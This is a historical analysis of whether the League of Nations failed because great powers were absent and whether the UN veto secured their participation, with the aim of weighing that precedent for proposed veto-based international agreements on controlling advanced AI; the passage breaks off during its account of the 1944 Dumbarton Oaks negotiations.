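# The League of Nations, the UN veto and great-power participation: what the precedent shows for joint control of AI

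## The argument and the two organisations it compares

The League of Nations (1920–1946) and the United Nations (founded in 1945) are the two general organisations that states have created to keep the peace among themselves. The League did not prevent the Second World War, and the victors replaced it with a body in which five states hold permanent seats and can each block a decision alone. According to a common account, the League collapsed because great powers stayed out or left, so the founders of the UN gave the strongest states special rights to bring them in and keep them in. A great power here means a state so strong that a security organisation would face unacceptable losses or expense if it enforced its decisions against that state's will or without its help.

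The inclusion argument is that an international body must give the strongest states special rights, because it fails when they are outside it. The jurist Richard Goldstone makes the UN part of this argument when he writes that there is "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out without permanent membership and the veto. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, quotes the passage as an example of writers treating the veto as a foregone conclusion. Similar reasoning about participation now appears in plans for joint control of advanced AI. Under joint control, several states would decide together whether, how and for what ends anyone builds and uses the most capable AI systems. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give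 every member of its governing council a veto.

The argument runs four claims together, and it is possible to accept some of them without the rest:

1. The League failed because great powers were outside it.
2. The founders of the UN drew that lesson and paid for the great powers' participation with privilege.
3. The payment worked.
4. Control of advanced AI is similar enough to the problem of 1945 for the same payment to make sense.

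Each part of the argument depends on different evidence. For the League's failure, the evidence is its record of which great powers were missing at each crisis and whether those present acted. For the UN founders' motives, it is the negotiating papers of 1943 to 1945. Whether granting the veto worked is harder to settle, partly because "worked" can mean that the great powers joined and stayed, or that the UN then kept the peace better than it would have done otherwise. Formal models of bargaining help to show when a privilege secures participation and what the other members lose by granting it, and the withdrawals, vetoes and deadlocks since 1945 are the practical test. For AI, the nearest evidence comes from earlier attempts to control dangerous technology, read alongside the terms of the AI proposals.

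There is some reason to treat the claims separately. James writes that wartime leaders drew lessons from several of the League's problems, including the absence of the United States, an excess of vetoes, the lack of any power to command a military response, and the Soviet Union's resentment after its expulsion. Only some of these are arguments for giving great powers privileges, and the complaint about vetoes is on its face an argument against doing so. James also maintains that the number of vetoes, who held them and what they covered could all have been different. If so, the great powers may have needed some inducement to join, but not the particular veto they received.

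The League of Nations had a veto, contrary to a misconception that distorts the comparison with the UN. A veto is one member's right to block a decision that otherwise has enough votes to pass. On most questions, every member of the League's Council had one, including the great powers, which also held permanent seats. The main change in 1945 was to restrict the veto to the great powers. Both organisations were therefore power-accommodating arrangements, bodies whose rules give stronger members more say through permanent seats, vetoes or weighted votes, though the UN went much further.

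### The League of Nations

The League's constitution was the Covenant, 26 articles that formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles and came into force on 10 January 1920. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. Article 4 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations*, as published by UN Geneva, gave seats on the smaller Council to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and to four other states that the Assembly selected. The five powers were to hold permanent seats, which were not subject to election.

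The League's designers planned for the great powers to hold a majority on the Council, with five permanent seats to four elected ones. The United States did not join, which left four of each, and the League then increased the elected seats to six in 1922, nine in 1926, ten in 1933 and eleven in 1936. The new permanent seats for Germany and the Soviet Union were too few to give the great powers a majority.

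Numbers mattered less than they would under majority voting, because Article 5 required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. This unanimity rule gave every voting member a veto in both the Council and the Assembly. By James's count, the League had up to 15 vetoes in the Council and, at peak membership, 58 in the Assembly.

The rule had exceptions. A simple majority settled questions of procedure, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. More important for the great powers, Article 15 excluded the parties' votes when the Council or the Assembly reported on a dispute. This was an early form of abstention rule, under which a state may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan over its actions in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against it, and that vote did not count. Article 11, the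 more general provision on threats of war, had no such exception. In a joint statement of 1945, the four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference pointed out that the League had handled most disputes under Article 11, where even the parties had to vote in favour. The United Nations reprints the statement in *Article 27*, a digest of Security Council voting practice.

Members also took on duties that applied without a vote. Under Article 10 they undertook to respect and preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression, and the Council was to "advise" on the means. If a member went to war in breach of its promises to try arbitration, a court or the Council first, Article 16 deemed it to have committed an act of war against all the others, and they undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Covenant was much weaker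 on military force, since the Council could only recommend what each government should contribute. Article 16 also allowed the Council to expel a violator if all the other members on the Council agreed.

These automatic duties explain why a state with a veto could still fear membership. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, written for the AI research group Forethought, Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the American rejection of the League to the lack of a veto. They call their conclusions tentative, and this one is mistaken. The United States would have had a veto in both the Council and the Assembly. Its senators objected chiefly to the Article 10 guarantee, which no veto could remove.

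A member could leave on two years' notice, which is why the departures below each have two dates.

| Great power | Entry | Permanent Council seat | Notice of withdrawal | End of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Never joined | Reserved in 1919, never taken up | – | – |
| Britain | 10 January 1920 | From 1920 | None | Member until the League dissolved in April 1946 |
| France | 10 January 1920 | From 1920 | 19 April 1941, by the Vichy government; Free French leaders disowned it in April 1943 | Member until the League dissolved in April 1946 |
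| Italy | 10 January 1920 | From 1920 | 11 December 1937 | 10 December 1939 |
| Japan | 10 January 1920 | From 1920 | 27 March 1933 | 27 March 1935 |
| Germany | 8 September 1926 | From 8 September 1926 | 19 or 21 October 1933 | 21 October 1935 |
| Soviet Union | 18 September 1934 | From 18 September 1934 | None | Expelled on 14 December 1939 |

Most of these dates are in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the US State Department's annotated edition, and UN Geneva's *Chronology* (2022) confirms those for Japan and the Soviet entry. The State Department dates Germany's notice to 19 October 1933, and UN Geneva dates it to 21 October. Both have Germany leaving on 21 October 1935, so the two-year notice period evidently ran from the later date. The Council voted to expel the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet attack on Finland, though James dates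 the expulsion to 1940, as do van der Merwe and Hadshar.

Of the seven great powers in the table, only the United States was outside the League throughout, so the phrase "great powers were outside" oversimplifies the record. For about six months, from September 1934 to March 1935, the other six were all formally members, though Japan and Germany had already given notice and Germany had stopped taking part. Excluding states that had given notice, the number of great powers in the League peaked at five, between Germany's entry in 1926 and Japan's notice in March 1933. The Manchurian crisis began during that period, in September 1931, when Japan, the aggressor, was a permanent member of the Council. The number fell to its lowest, two, in December 1939. Italy's withdrawal took effect on the 10th, and on the 14th the Council expelled the Soviet Union at its last meeting, leaving only Britain and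 France.

### The Security Council

The United Nations Charter has the same outline as the Covenant, with an assembly in which every member has one vote and a smaller council with primary responsibility for peace and security. In 1945 the Security Council had eleven members. The five permanent members were China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia later took over), Britain and the United States. The General Assembly elected the other six for two-year terms. An amendment that took effect on 31 August 1965 added four elected seats, for a total of fifteen, and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* sets out.

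The Security Council can decide procedural matters with any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The veto derives from this phrase in Article 27 of the Charter, which never uses the word "veto". If one permanent member votes against a proposal, the proposal fails even if all fourteen other members support it. An abstention does not block a proposal, and the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* describes abstaining as the option for a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to stop it.

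Elected members can still block a decision if enough of them withhold support. Under the original rules, the five permanent members needed two more votes, so five of the six elected members could block a decision. The permanent members now need four more votes, so blocking a decision takes seven of the ten elected members.

The Security Council's decisions also carry more force than the League Council's did. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry them out. The Security Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, order members to cut economic and diplomatic relations with a state, and authorise military action if those measures are inadequate. The League Council could mostly advise and recommend. The veto that permanent members received in 1945 therefore let each of them block binding orders, including orders to itself.

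The four sponsoring governments presented the new voting rule as a reduction in vetoes. Their statement said that the rule gave the permanent members no new right, since permanent members of the League Council "always had" a veto, and that the change was that elected members would have no individual veto. China had asked for the sentence about elected members, according to American delegation minutes in the US State Department's published records. The governments were defending their own privilege to states about to lose theirs, but the number of vetoes did fall, from as many as fifteen in the League Council to five. The American Historical Association, in *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), judged that the Charter broke with unanimity more widely and fully than any earlier treaty.

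The Charter compares less well with the Covenant when a great power is itself the accused. Under Article 15 of the Covenant, the accused power's vote did not count, and under Article 16 the other Council members could expel it, as they did the Soviet Union. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or military action against itself. It can also veto its own expulsion, because the General Assembly can expel a member only on the Security Council's recommendation. The sponsoring governments mentioned the League's Article 15 exception in a single clause and did not pursue the contrast. In 1945 the permanent members therefore kept a veto that other states lost, and also gained a protection against collective action that the Covenant had not fully given them.

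The list of recipients also fits the inclusion argument only in part. Germany, Italy and Japan had held permanent seats in the League and left it, but none of them received one in 1945 because they had lost the war. China, a League member since July 1920 without a permanent seat, now got one, and Britain and France had never left. That leaves the United States, which had refused to join the League, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled. The League's record gave the founders some reason to think these two powers would need an inducement to take part.

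## What the League's record shows about absent and departing great powers

The League's record only partly supports the claim that it failed because great powers were outside it. Japan and Italy left after the League had failed to stop them, so their departures can't explain those failures. Britain and France were members but held back from measures that they could have taken alone. The United States never joined, and American oil complicated the sanctions against Italy in 1935 and 1936. That episode is the best evidence for the claim, though American membership might not have changed the outcome.

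### Why the United States stayed out

U.S. membership in the League depended on the Senate approving the Treaty of Versailles, which required two-thirds of those voting. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed ratification with fourteen reservations. In November 1919 the Senate rejected that version by 55 votes to 39, and then rejected the treaty without reservations by 53 to 38, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. President Woodrow Wilson, the League's chief advocate, had told supporters to vote against the reservations. On 19 March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds, according to the history site findingDulcinea.

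Few senators voted for both versions of the treaty in November, so more than 70 of the 90 or so who took part were willing to join the League on some terms, but they could not agree on which.

The League already offered the United States a permanent Council seat and a veto. F. P. Walters, a former League official, wrote in *A History of the League of Nations* (1952) that the unanimity rule was partly a way to win over the Senate. Wilson also appealed to the rule in testimony from August 1919, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). He pointed out that the Council could only advise members on how to honour the guarantee in Article 10, and that it needed the American vote even to do that, unless the United States was itself a party to the dispute.

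This did not satisfy the critics, because the duty in Article 10 existed whether or not the Council voted. Root, in *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge*, complained of a "vast and incalculable obligation" to preserve other members' territory. He was a former secretary of state who supported arbitration and international courts, so he was not simply rejecting international organisation. A defence of the reservations in The Harvard Crimson in January 1920 argued that Americans alone should choose whether to send soldiers and sailors to protect distant lands. A vote in Geneva would not have given Congress that choice, because the president's delegate would have cast it.

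Lodge's second reservation stated that the United States assumed no obligation to preserve any other country's territory or independence. On 15 March 1920 the Senate voted 56 to 26 for an amended text that made an exception for cases where Congress ordered action (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). The exemption from Article 10 thus won slightly more than the two-thirds support that the treaty itself never reached.

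The narrow result in March suggests that an exemption might have brought the United States in if Wilson had accepted it. Other great powers would have had to accept it too, since the November text, in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), made ratification conditional on the agreement of at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The episode gives some support to the idea that special terms can secure a great power's membership, but the terms have to meet that state's actual objection. They also have a drawback, because small states would have had less reason to rely on the Article 10 guarantee if the richest member was exempt.

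### Manchuria

On 18 September 1931 Japanese army officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The army used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League three days later under Article 11. On 24 October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw its troops by 16 November. Japan cast the only vote against, and the resolution failed because Article 11 had no exception to the unanimity rule.

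The October vote is the clearest case of a great power using its League veto to protect itself, but it is a poor example of harm from an absent power. Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy were all permanent members, and even the United States attended the October discussions through its consul in Geneva, Prentiss Gilbert. The Council had invited him over Japan's objection by treating the invitation as a matter of procedure.

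In December the Council agreed, with Japan's consent, to send a commission of inquiry under the British peer Lord Lytton. Its other members came from France, Germany, Italy and the United States. By the time the commission reached Manchuria in April 1932, the Japanese army had set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo. The Lytton report, published in October 1932, rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and attributed the new state to the presence of Japanese troops, but acknowledged that Japan had legitimate grievances and economic interests in the region. It recommended an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty.

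China had meanwhile moved the dispute to Article 15, under which the parties' votes did not count, and then to the Assembly. On 24 February 1933, 42 states voted for a report that adopted most of Lytton's findings, and Siam abstained. The Assembly called on Japan to withdraw its troops to the railway zone and asked members not to recognise Manchukuo. It imposed no sanctions, and Japan extended its occupation into the neighbouring province of Jehol.

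The veto is hard to blame for the outcome, because Japan could not block the Assembly's resolution and the League still did nothing that could have forced Japan to withdraw from Manchuria. Britain had left the gold standard three days after the railway explosion and its naval base at Singapore was unfinished, so its government did not want a confrontation in East Asia. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions. His secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains, and League members adopted the same policy in March. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries best placed to put military pressure on Japan, were both outside the League, which gives the inclusion argument some support. But the American government took part in the diplomacy and chose not to go further, and the Soviet government was trying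 to negotiate a non-aggression pact with Japan.

Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month after the Assembly vote, some eighteen months after the invasion began. It left because the League had condemned it, so its departure cannot explain why the League had failed to protect China. A better argument for a great-power veto is that the League lost a permanent member by condemning Japan and gained nothing for China. Japan might have remained a member if it could have blocked the condemnation, but that power would not have ended its occupation of Manchuria.

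### Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, on 3 October 1935. This time the League reacted within days. The Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and Italy's vote did not count. Some fifty governments endorsed the finding in the Assembly. To avoid needing unanimity again, they then agreed the sanctions in a separate committee, where each government decided for itself what to do. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* names eight members that opposed sanctions, including Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Venezuela, but describes compliance as almost complete.

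The sanctions took effect on 18 November 1935 and covered arms, loans, imports from Italy and some exports to it. They left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel, and Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* adds copper and cotton. League members explained the omissions by saying that Italy could buy these goods from countries outside the League, notably the United States. They discussed a wider embargo on 2 November, postponed it, and dropped it in January on the grounds that it would probably not work.

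Britain and France had other reasons to go slowly. Both wanted the League as a check on Germany and Italy as an ally against it. Ristuccia argues that they tried to keep both but lost them, and attributes the League's failure largely to this ambiguous policy. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia and economic control over much of the rest. The plan leaked to the press, and the public reaction in Britain forced Hoare to resign. On 2 March 1936 his successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them.

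Britain could also have closed the Suez Canal, which it controlled and which Italian troops and supplies passed through to reach East Africa. This measure did not depend on anyone's exports. According to a history by Esmonde Robertson that Ristuccia quotes, the British Admiralty believed that a blockade and the closure of the canal would by themselves have brought Italy "to her knees". The two governments ruled this out because it could have led to war with Italy.

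Italian forces entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936. The League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions, and EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* dates their lifting to 15 July. Italy, like Japan, left well after the League's failure, giving notice of withdrawal in December 1937, seventeen months after the sanctions ended. Of the great powers, only Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union were members throughout the war in Ethiopia.

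### The effect of absent powers on the sanctions

Italy produced very little of its own fuel, which makes it possible to estimate how much the absent powers mattered. A League committee of experts studied the oil question from 3 to 12 February 1936, and Gilbert summarised its findings in a telegram to Washington (*765.84/3723*). The committee found that an embargo by all the sanctioning states would be effective if the United States limited its exports to Italy to their normal pre-1935 level. If the sanctioning states acted alone, they would only make oil "more difficult and expensive" for Italy to buy.

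The United States mattered because its companies could replace whatever other suppliers stopped selling to Italy, even though it was not Italy's main supplier. A newspaper report of February 1936, reproduced in Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*, puts the American share of Italy's petrol imports in 1934 at 6.6 per cent. Gilbert noted that American exports to Italy had already risen sharply in the previous few months.

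Ristuccia estimated Italy's monthly demand for crude oil from data for 1930 to 1935, and then calculated what an embargo would have done. The result depends almost entirely on what "normal" American exports means:

- If the United States had kept to its highest monthly delivery of the period, about 11,400 tonnes, Italy would have received 72 per cent of the crude it needed. The Italian government could have closed the gap by raising the price of oil relative to wages, with little loss of industrial production.
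- If the United States had kept to its average delivery, about 2,000 tonnes a month, industrial production would have fallen by around 80 per cent.

These figures cover only crude oil. Italy imported and produced about 236,000 tonnes of crude in 1935, while the League's experts put its consumption of all petroleum at 3.5 million tonnes. Most of the petroleum Italy used arrived already refined. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), includes fuel oil and residual oil and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that a League embargo could have succeeded as long as the United States held its exports of each product at peacetime levels, even without joining the embargo or the League.

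Germany's supply of coal to Italy is a stronger example of an absent power undermining sanctions. By Ristuccia's estimate, Italy would have needed 11.0 million tonnes of coal during the eight months of sanctions, including 6.4 million for industry. A League embargo would have left it with 8.6 million tonnes, enough for industry and part of the heating demand, but 4.7 million of those tonnes came from Germany. Without them, Italy would have had about 3.9 million tonnes, well short of what its industry alone required. Germany had held a permanent seat and a veto in the League for seven years before it gave notice, so these privileges did not stop it from leaving.

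Even a fuel embargo might not have saved Ethiopia in time. The experts calculated that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. An embargo imposed at the end of their meeting would therefore have taken full effect in the middle or end of May 1936, after Addis Ababa had fallen. One that began with the other sanctions in November 1935 would have taken full effect in February or early March. But Italy had stocks of at least 700,000 tonnes in December 1935, and its forces in the theatre of war used no more than 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had first claim on those stocks, it could have fought for nearly two years, although the civilian economy would have suffered. According to the memoir of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that sanctions on such materials would have forced Italy to retreat "within a week", but this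 is hard to reconcile with the size of the stocks.

### Whether American membership would have changed the outcome

On paper, Article 16 would have required the United States, as a member, to cut off trade with an aggressor, including oil. League governments would then have lost their main justification for leaving oil off the sanctions list. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the Senate's decision as the fifth worst in American foreign policy.

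In 1935, Article 16 required every League member to cut off all trade with Italy, but none did. They chose limited sanctions and planned to tighten them gradually. It is not obvious why the United States, as a member, would have taken Article 16 more literally than Britain did.

The Senate never ratified the treaty, and the only version to win a majority there included reservations. The Article 10 reservation, as it stood on 18 March 1920 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*), disclaimed any duty to defend other countries by military force or by "any form of economic discrimination". If the United States had joined on those terms, it could have stayed out of an oil embargo on Italy without breaking its commitments, unless Congress voted otherwise. According to a review at Bunk, the Senate refused to give President Franklin Roosevelt the authority to impose such an embargo. The Senate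 would probably have had the final say whether or not the United States was a member.

Fifteen years of membership might have changed what Congress was willing to do. American politicians would have taken part in earlier disputes, and a president could have presented an embargo as an existing obligation. Some contemporaries thought American policy could be influenced even without membership. The *Manchester Guardian* argued in February 1936 that a League embargo would strengthen those Americans who did not want their country to keep supplying an unjust war. Ristuccia believes Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to cooperate if they had been firmer, but describes this as a personal opinion.

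American absence may have done more damage in 1919 and 1920 than in the 1930s. At Versailles, Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised to defend France against an unprovoked German attack. The British promise was binding only if the United States ratified a parallel treaty. The Senate never voted on that treaty, so both guarantees lapsed. France then had to look for security elsewhere, which hardened its position on German disarmament and made its governments more anxious to keep Italy's friendship in 1935. If this is right, the damage came from the lack of an American military commitment to France, which League membership with Lodge's reservations would not have supplied.

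Manchuria supports the same conclusion as Ethiopia, because the American government joined the diplomacy there but still refused to consider sanctions. In both crises, the League lacked American willingness to make sacrifices, which membership might have encouraged but could not have guaranteed.

### Germany's withdrawal and the Soviet expulsion

The timing of Germany's departure fits the inclusion argument better. Hitler's government announced in October 1933 that it was leaving both the League and the Disarmament Conference. Germany's main breaches of the peace settlement came later, including the occupation of the Rhineland in March 1936. Germany left because it wanted to rearm and the other powers would not grant it immediate equality in weapons. Its seat on the Council gave it a say in the League's decisions, but the limits on its army came from the Treaty of Versailles. To keep Germany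 in, the other members would have had to concede the rearmament that they wanted the League to prevent.

The League expelled the Soviet Union, which it had never done to Japan, Italy or Germany. Finland appealed to the League after the Soviet attack, and the Assembly condemned the attack. The Council voted for expulsion in December 1939, two weeks after the invasion, with seven members in favour and the others abstaining or absent. The League acted far faster than it had over Manchuria.

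When the League expelled the Soviet Union, the Second World War was more than three months old, so the expulsion cannot have caused the League's failure to prevent it. Nor did the expulsion save Finland, which had to give up territory in the peace of March 1940. Its main effect was on later negotiations, where Stalin cited it to justify a broad veto. The expulsion is the one clear case in which a veto would have kept a great power in the League, but it happened when the League had almost nothing left to decide.

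### Competing explanations of the League's failure

Historians who stress the absent powers also have to account for how the members behaved. In *The Demand for External Security by Domestic Choices*, Eloranta (2002) writes that the League's failure to include all the important powers was of "paramount importance", but also describes a long disagreement between Britain and France, the two great powers that never left. France wanted a permanent international force, or at least close military cooperation, and would not disarm without one or the other. Britain refused to make such binding commitments. The historian George Scott, whom Eloranta quotes, thought that British influence was often decisive in keeping the League out of disputes altogether.

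Small states were not always more willing than great powers to support coercion. Denmark, Norway and Sweden opposed even economic sanctions and favoured disarmament without any security guarantee. Finland and Czechoslovakia, which had more dangerous neighbours, wanted guarantees before disarmament. Giving small states more or fewer votes would not have made the League firmer.

The unanimity rule explains less of the League's failures than people often assume. It blocked the Council resolution of October 1931, but League members found ways around it in 1933 and 1935. Both times, the remaining obstacle was that governments were unwilling to do more.

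Another explanation is that the League had no army. In the classic version, as Maiolo summarises it, the peacemakers of 1919 imposed harsh terms on Germany without creating the forces and alliances needed to uphold them. This description is accurate, but the explanation partly overlaps with the one based on British and French reluctance. The League had no army because its leading members did not want it to have one, and Britain had a navy that could have closed the route to Ethiopia.

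E. H. Carr, a British diplomat turned historian, made a more basic criticism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He argued that the League's supporters had mistaken the interests of the satisfied powers for everyone's interests. Britain and France benefited from the 1919 settlement and could therefore present preserving it as peace, while Germany, Italy and Japan wanted to change it. *Historiography of the League of Nations* summarises Carr's position as the view that power, not idealism, ensures peace. Founders who took that view would have reason to build an organisation around the strongest states. But Carr's argument also suggests a limit to what privileges can do, since a permanent seat, which all three dissatisfied powers had, does not reconcile a state to borders it wants to overturn.

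More recent historians have questioned whether the League should be judged by its collapse in the 1930s. Susan Pedersen's review essay *Back to the League of Nations* (2007) draws on a revival of research into international organisations. According to the Legal History Blog (2007), it emphasises the League's other tasks, which included protecting minorities in the new states of Europe and overseeing the administration of former German and Ottoman territories. Ruth Henig's *The Peace That Never Was* (2019) treats the League as a first experiment from which the UN inherited much of its design, and places much of the blame for its collapse on the member governments. Zara Steiner's *The Lights that Failed* (2005) similarly argues that the League supplemented great-power diplomacy but never replaced it, so its success depended on whether the most powerful states chose to use it.

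Steiner's view is the most helpful for assessing the inclusion argument because it distinguishes belonging to the League from using it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan were all members in 1931, and none of them used the League to stop the invasion of Manchuria. Overy (2024) similarly observes that major powers inside and outside the League kept pursuing their own interests through regional pacts and bilateral treaties.

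Maiolo and Robson (2025) argue in *The League of Nations* that the League's overriding purpose was to secure control over the world's resources, weapons and populations for its leading powers, among which they count the United States. They reject the view that it was a flawed but well-meant experiment. If they are right, the League served great-power interests closely, and the formal absence of the United States mattered less than the usual account assumes. But their argument is about the League's purpose, and a body built to serve its leading powers could still have failed because those powers came into conflict.

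Eloranta has used data on military spending to test whether League members trusted the League to protect them. If an alliance credibly protects all its members, small members can spend less on defence and rely on the large ones. Economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO in 1964, when richer allies spent a larger share of their income on defence. If League members had the same trust in the League, the pattern should also appear between the wars.

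Eloranta looked for signs that smaller states relied on the great powers for defence, using data from 1920 to 1938 on Britain, France and nine smaller European countries. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on the military was 0.26 in 1925, 0.35 in 1930 and 0.46 in 1935. None was statistically significant. Each country's share of the group's total military spending was strongly correlated with its share of the group's economic resources, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. States spent roughly in proportion to their means, as they might have done if the League had offered no protection.

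Eloranta (2011), in *Why did the League of Nations fail?*, concludes that the League did not work as an alliance and that this encouraged the arms race of the 1930s. The argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. In Eloranta's illustration, two states gain 4 each if both limit their spending and lose 12 each if both escalate. If only one escalates, it gains 8 and the other loses 16. Without trust or an outside guarantee, both escalate.

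With eleven countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of free riding. The sample also leaves out the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, so it cannot show what their membership would have changed. Eloranta's 2011 conclusion that the League was "doomed from the outset" by contradictions in its design goes further than these results, which show only that European members did not behave as if the League protected them. That behavior is consistent with the great powers being missing, or with Britain and France being present but unreliable.

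In a later article, *Pro Bono Publico*, Eloranta found that the lack of clear leadership by either the United States or Britain destabilised the international system and raised military spending. The United States had never joined the League, while Britain had held a permanent seat and a veto since 1920.

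## What the negotiators of 1943 to 1945 said and traded

The second claim in the inclusion argument is that the UN's founders blamed the League's failure on the absence of great powers and offered the veto to secure their participation. The diplomatic papers support only part of this. By the autumn of 1944, the four governments that drafted the Charter (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) all wanted a great-power veto over the use of force, so none had to bargain with the others for it. They disagreed about the abstention rule, which would determine whether a great power accused of aggression could veto action against itself.

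| Date | Proposal | Veto on force or sanctions against oneself | Veto on peaceful settlement of one's own disputes | Veto on discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1943 | American plan | No | No | Not specified |
| August–September 1944 | Soviet position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| August–September 1944 | British and American position | No | No | No |
| December 1944 to February 1945 | Roosevelt's proposal, adopted at Yalta | Yes | No | In dispute until June |
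| June 1945 | Final rule | Yes | No | No |

### The American plan of 1943

On 29 December 1943 Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, sent President Roosevelt a plan for the new organisation (State Department, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, 1943). The four powers would have permanent seats on a small council and elected members would fill the rest, although the drafters also considered a council of the four powers alone. They justified the permanent seats by the "exceptional responsibilities" of certain nations for international security. The whole plan assumed that the four would not go to war with one another, and that each would keep adequate forces and be willing to use them against an aggressor. Britain and France had shown in the 1930s that League membership alone did not guarantee that willingness.

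Most council decisions would need a two-thirds majority. For decisions to impose a settlement, identify an aggressor or use force, the drafters could not agree on a rule and offered two. The first was unanimity among the permanent members. Under the second, three of the four could overrule the fourth, and there were three versions of what the outvoted power would then owe:

- It had to carry out the decision like everyone else.
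- If it had voted against, it could stay out of the action but not obstruct it. A power that had only abstained was still bound.
- It could stay out whether it had voted against or abstained, but could not obstruct.

A veto combines the right to refuse to take part with the right to stop everyone else, and the last two versions separate them. In his 1919 reservation on Article 10, Lodge had asked only for the right to refuse. Roosevelt approved the plan in general terms in February 1944, but by that autumn the American negotiators were leaning towards requiring unanimity on all matters of substance.

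Under either rule, the council would not count the vote of any state directly involved in a dispute. The first detailed American plan therefore included a full abstention rule, which the United States later gave up in part.

### The deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

The four powers sent delegations to Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and Stalin did not want to negotiate with Japan's enemy China. The British and Americans therefore met the Soviet delegation first and then the Chinese delegation.

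The Soviet delegation wanted permanent members to keep their votes, and hence their vetoes, in their own disputes. The British wanted to bar every party to a dispute from voting on it. The Americans, whose July draft had promised only a special procedure for such cases, sided with the British.

On 8 September Roosevelt tried to win over the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, in a meeting that Stettinius describes in *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State*. Roosevelt compared the powers to a husband and wife in trouble, who may each state their case but never vote on it. He also used the Senate as an argument for narrowing the veto, warning that the Soviet proposal would meet difficulty there, though he thought he could persuade senators to accept the immediate use of force.

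Stalin was not persuaded, and in his reply of 14 September, *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt* (1944), he insisted on unanimity "on all questions, including those which directly relate to one of these nations". He argued that the agreement at the Tehran conference in 1943 depended on unanimity, and complained of "absurd prejudices" against the Soviet Union.

The abstention rule would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the other great powers. James points out that the United States and Britain expected to have many friends on the Council, whereas the Soviet Union in 1945 would have none. The Southland Times' *Western Powers and Russia* (1944) reported a more specific worry, that Poland or the Baltic states might ask the new organisation for territory that the Soviet government regarded as its own. The League's expulsion of the Soviet Union in 1939 had also shown Stalin what other states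 could do when the accused power had no veto.

Opponents of the Soviet position also drew on the League. A press report of September 1944 in Papers Past warned that the Soviet rule would put the new organisation in the same position as the League, where an aggressor could block action by opposing it. That was only partly accurate, since Article 15 of the Covenant had excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute. Still, the report shows that opponents could use the League's record to argue for a narrower veto, just as Stalin could use it to argue for a wider one.

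On 13 September, after Gromyko had rejected the latest Anglo-American approach, officials from the three delegations worked out an informal compromise in a few hours. A great power could veto enforcement but could not vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute. TimeGhost's *America at war! (1941–)*, which reprints American papers, includes the text. The compromise is close to the rule in today's Charter. The officials who drafted it seemed satisfied, but their governments did not adopt it. Hull preferred to leave the question to a general conference, where pressure from other states might force the Soviet Union to change its position.

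A week later the American group recommended adjourning. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944) lists the group's concerns, including that delay would strengthen isolationists at home and put American participation at risk. This is strong evidence for the second claim because it shows American officials planning around a possible repeat of 1919, although the great power they feared losing was their own country.

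The deadlock also worried smaller countries. Owen Dixon, the Australian minister in Washington, gave Foreign Minister Herbert Evatt his personal opinion that it would be better to accept the Soviet demand than to end the talks without agreement (*292 Dixon to Evatt*). Evatt later led the opposition to the veto.

### Absence or disagreement

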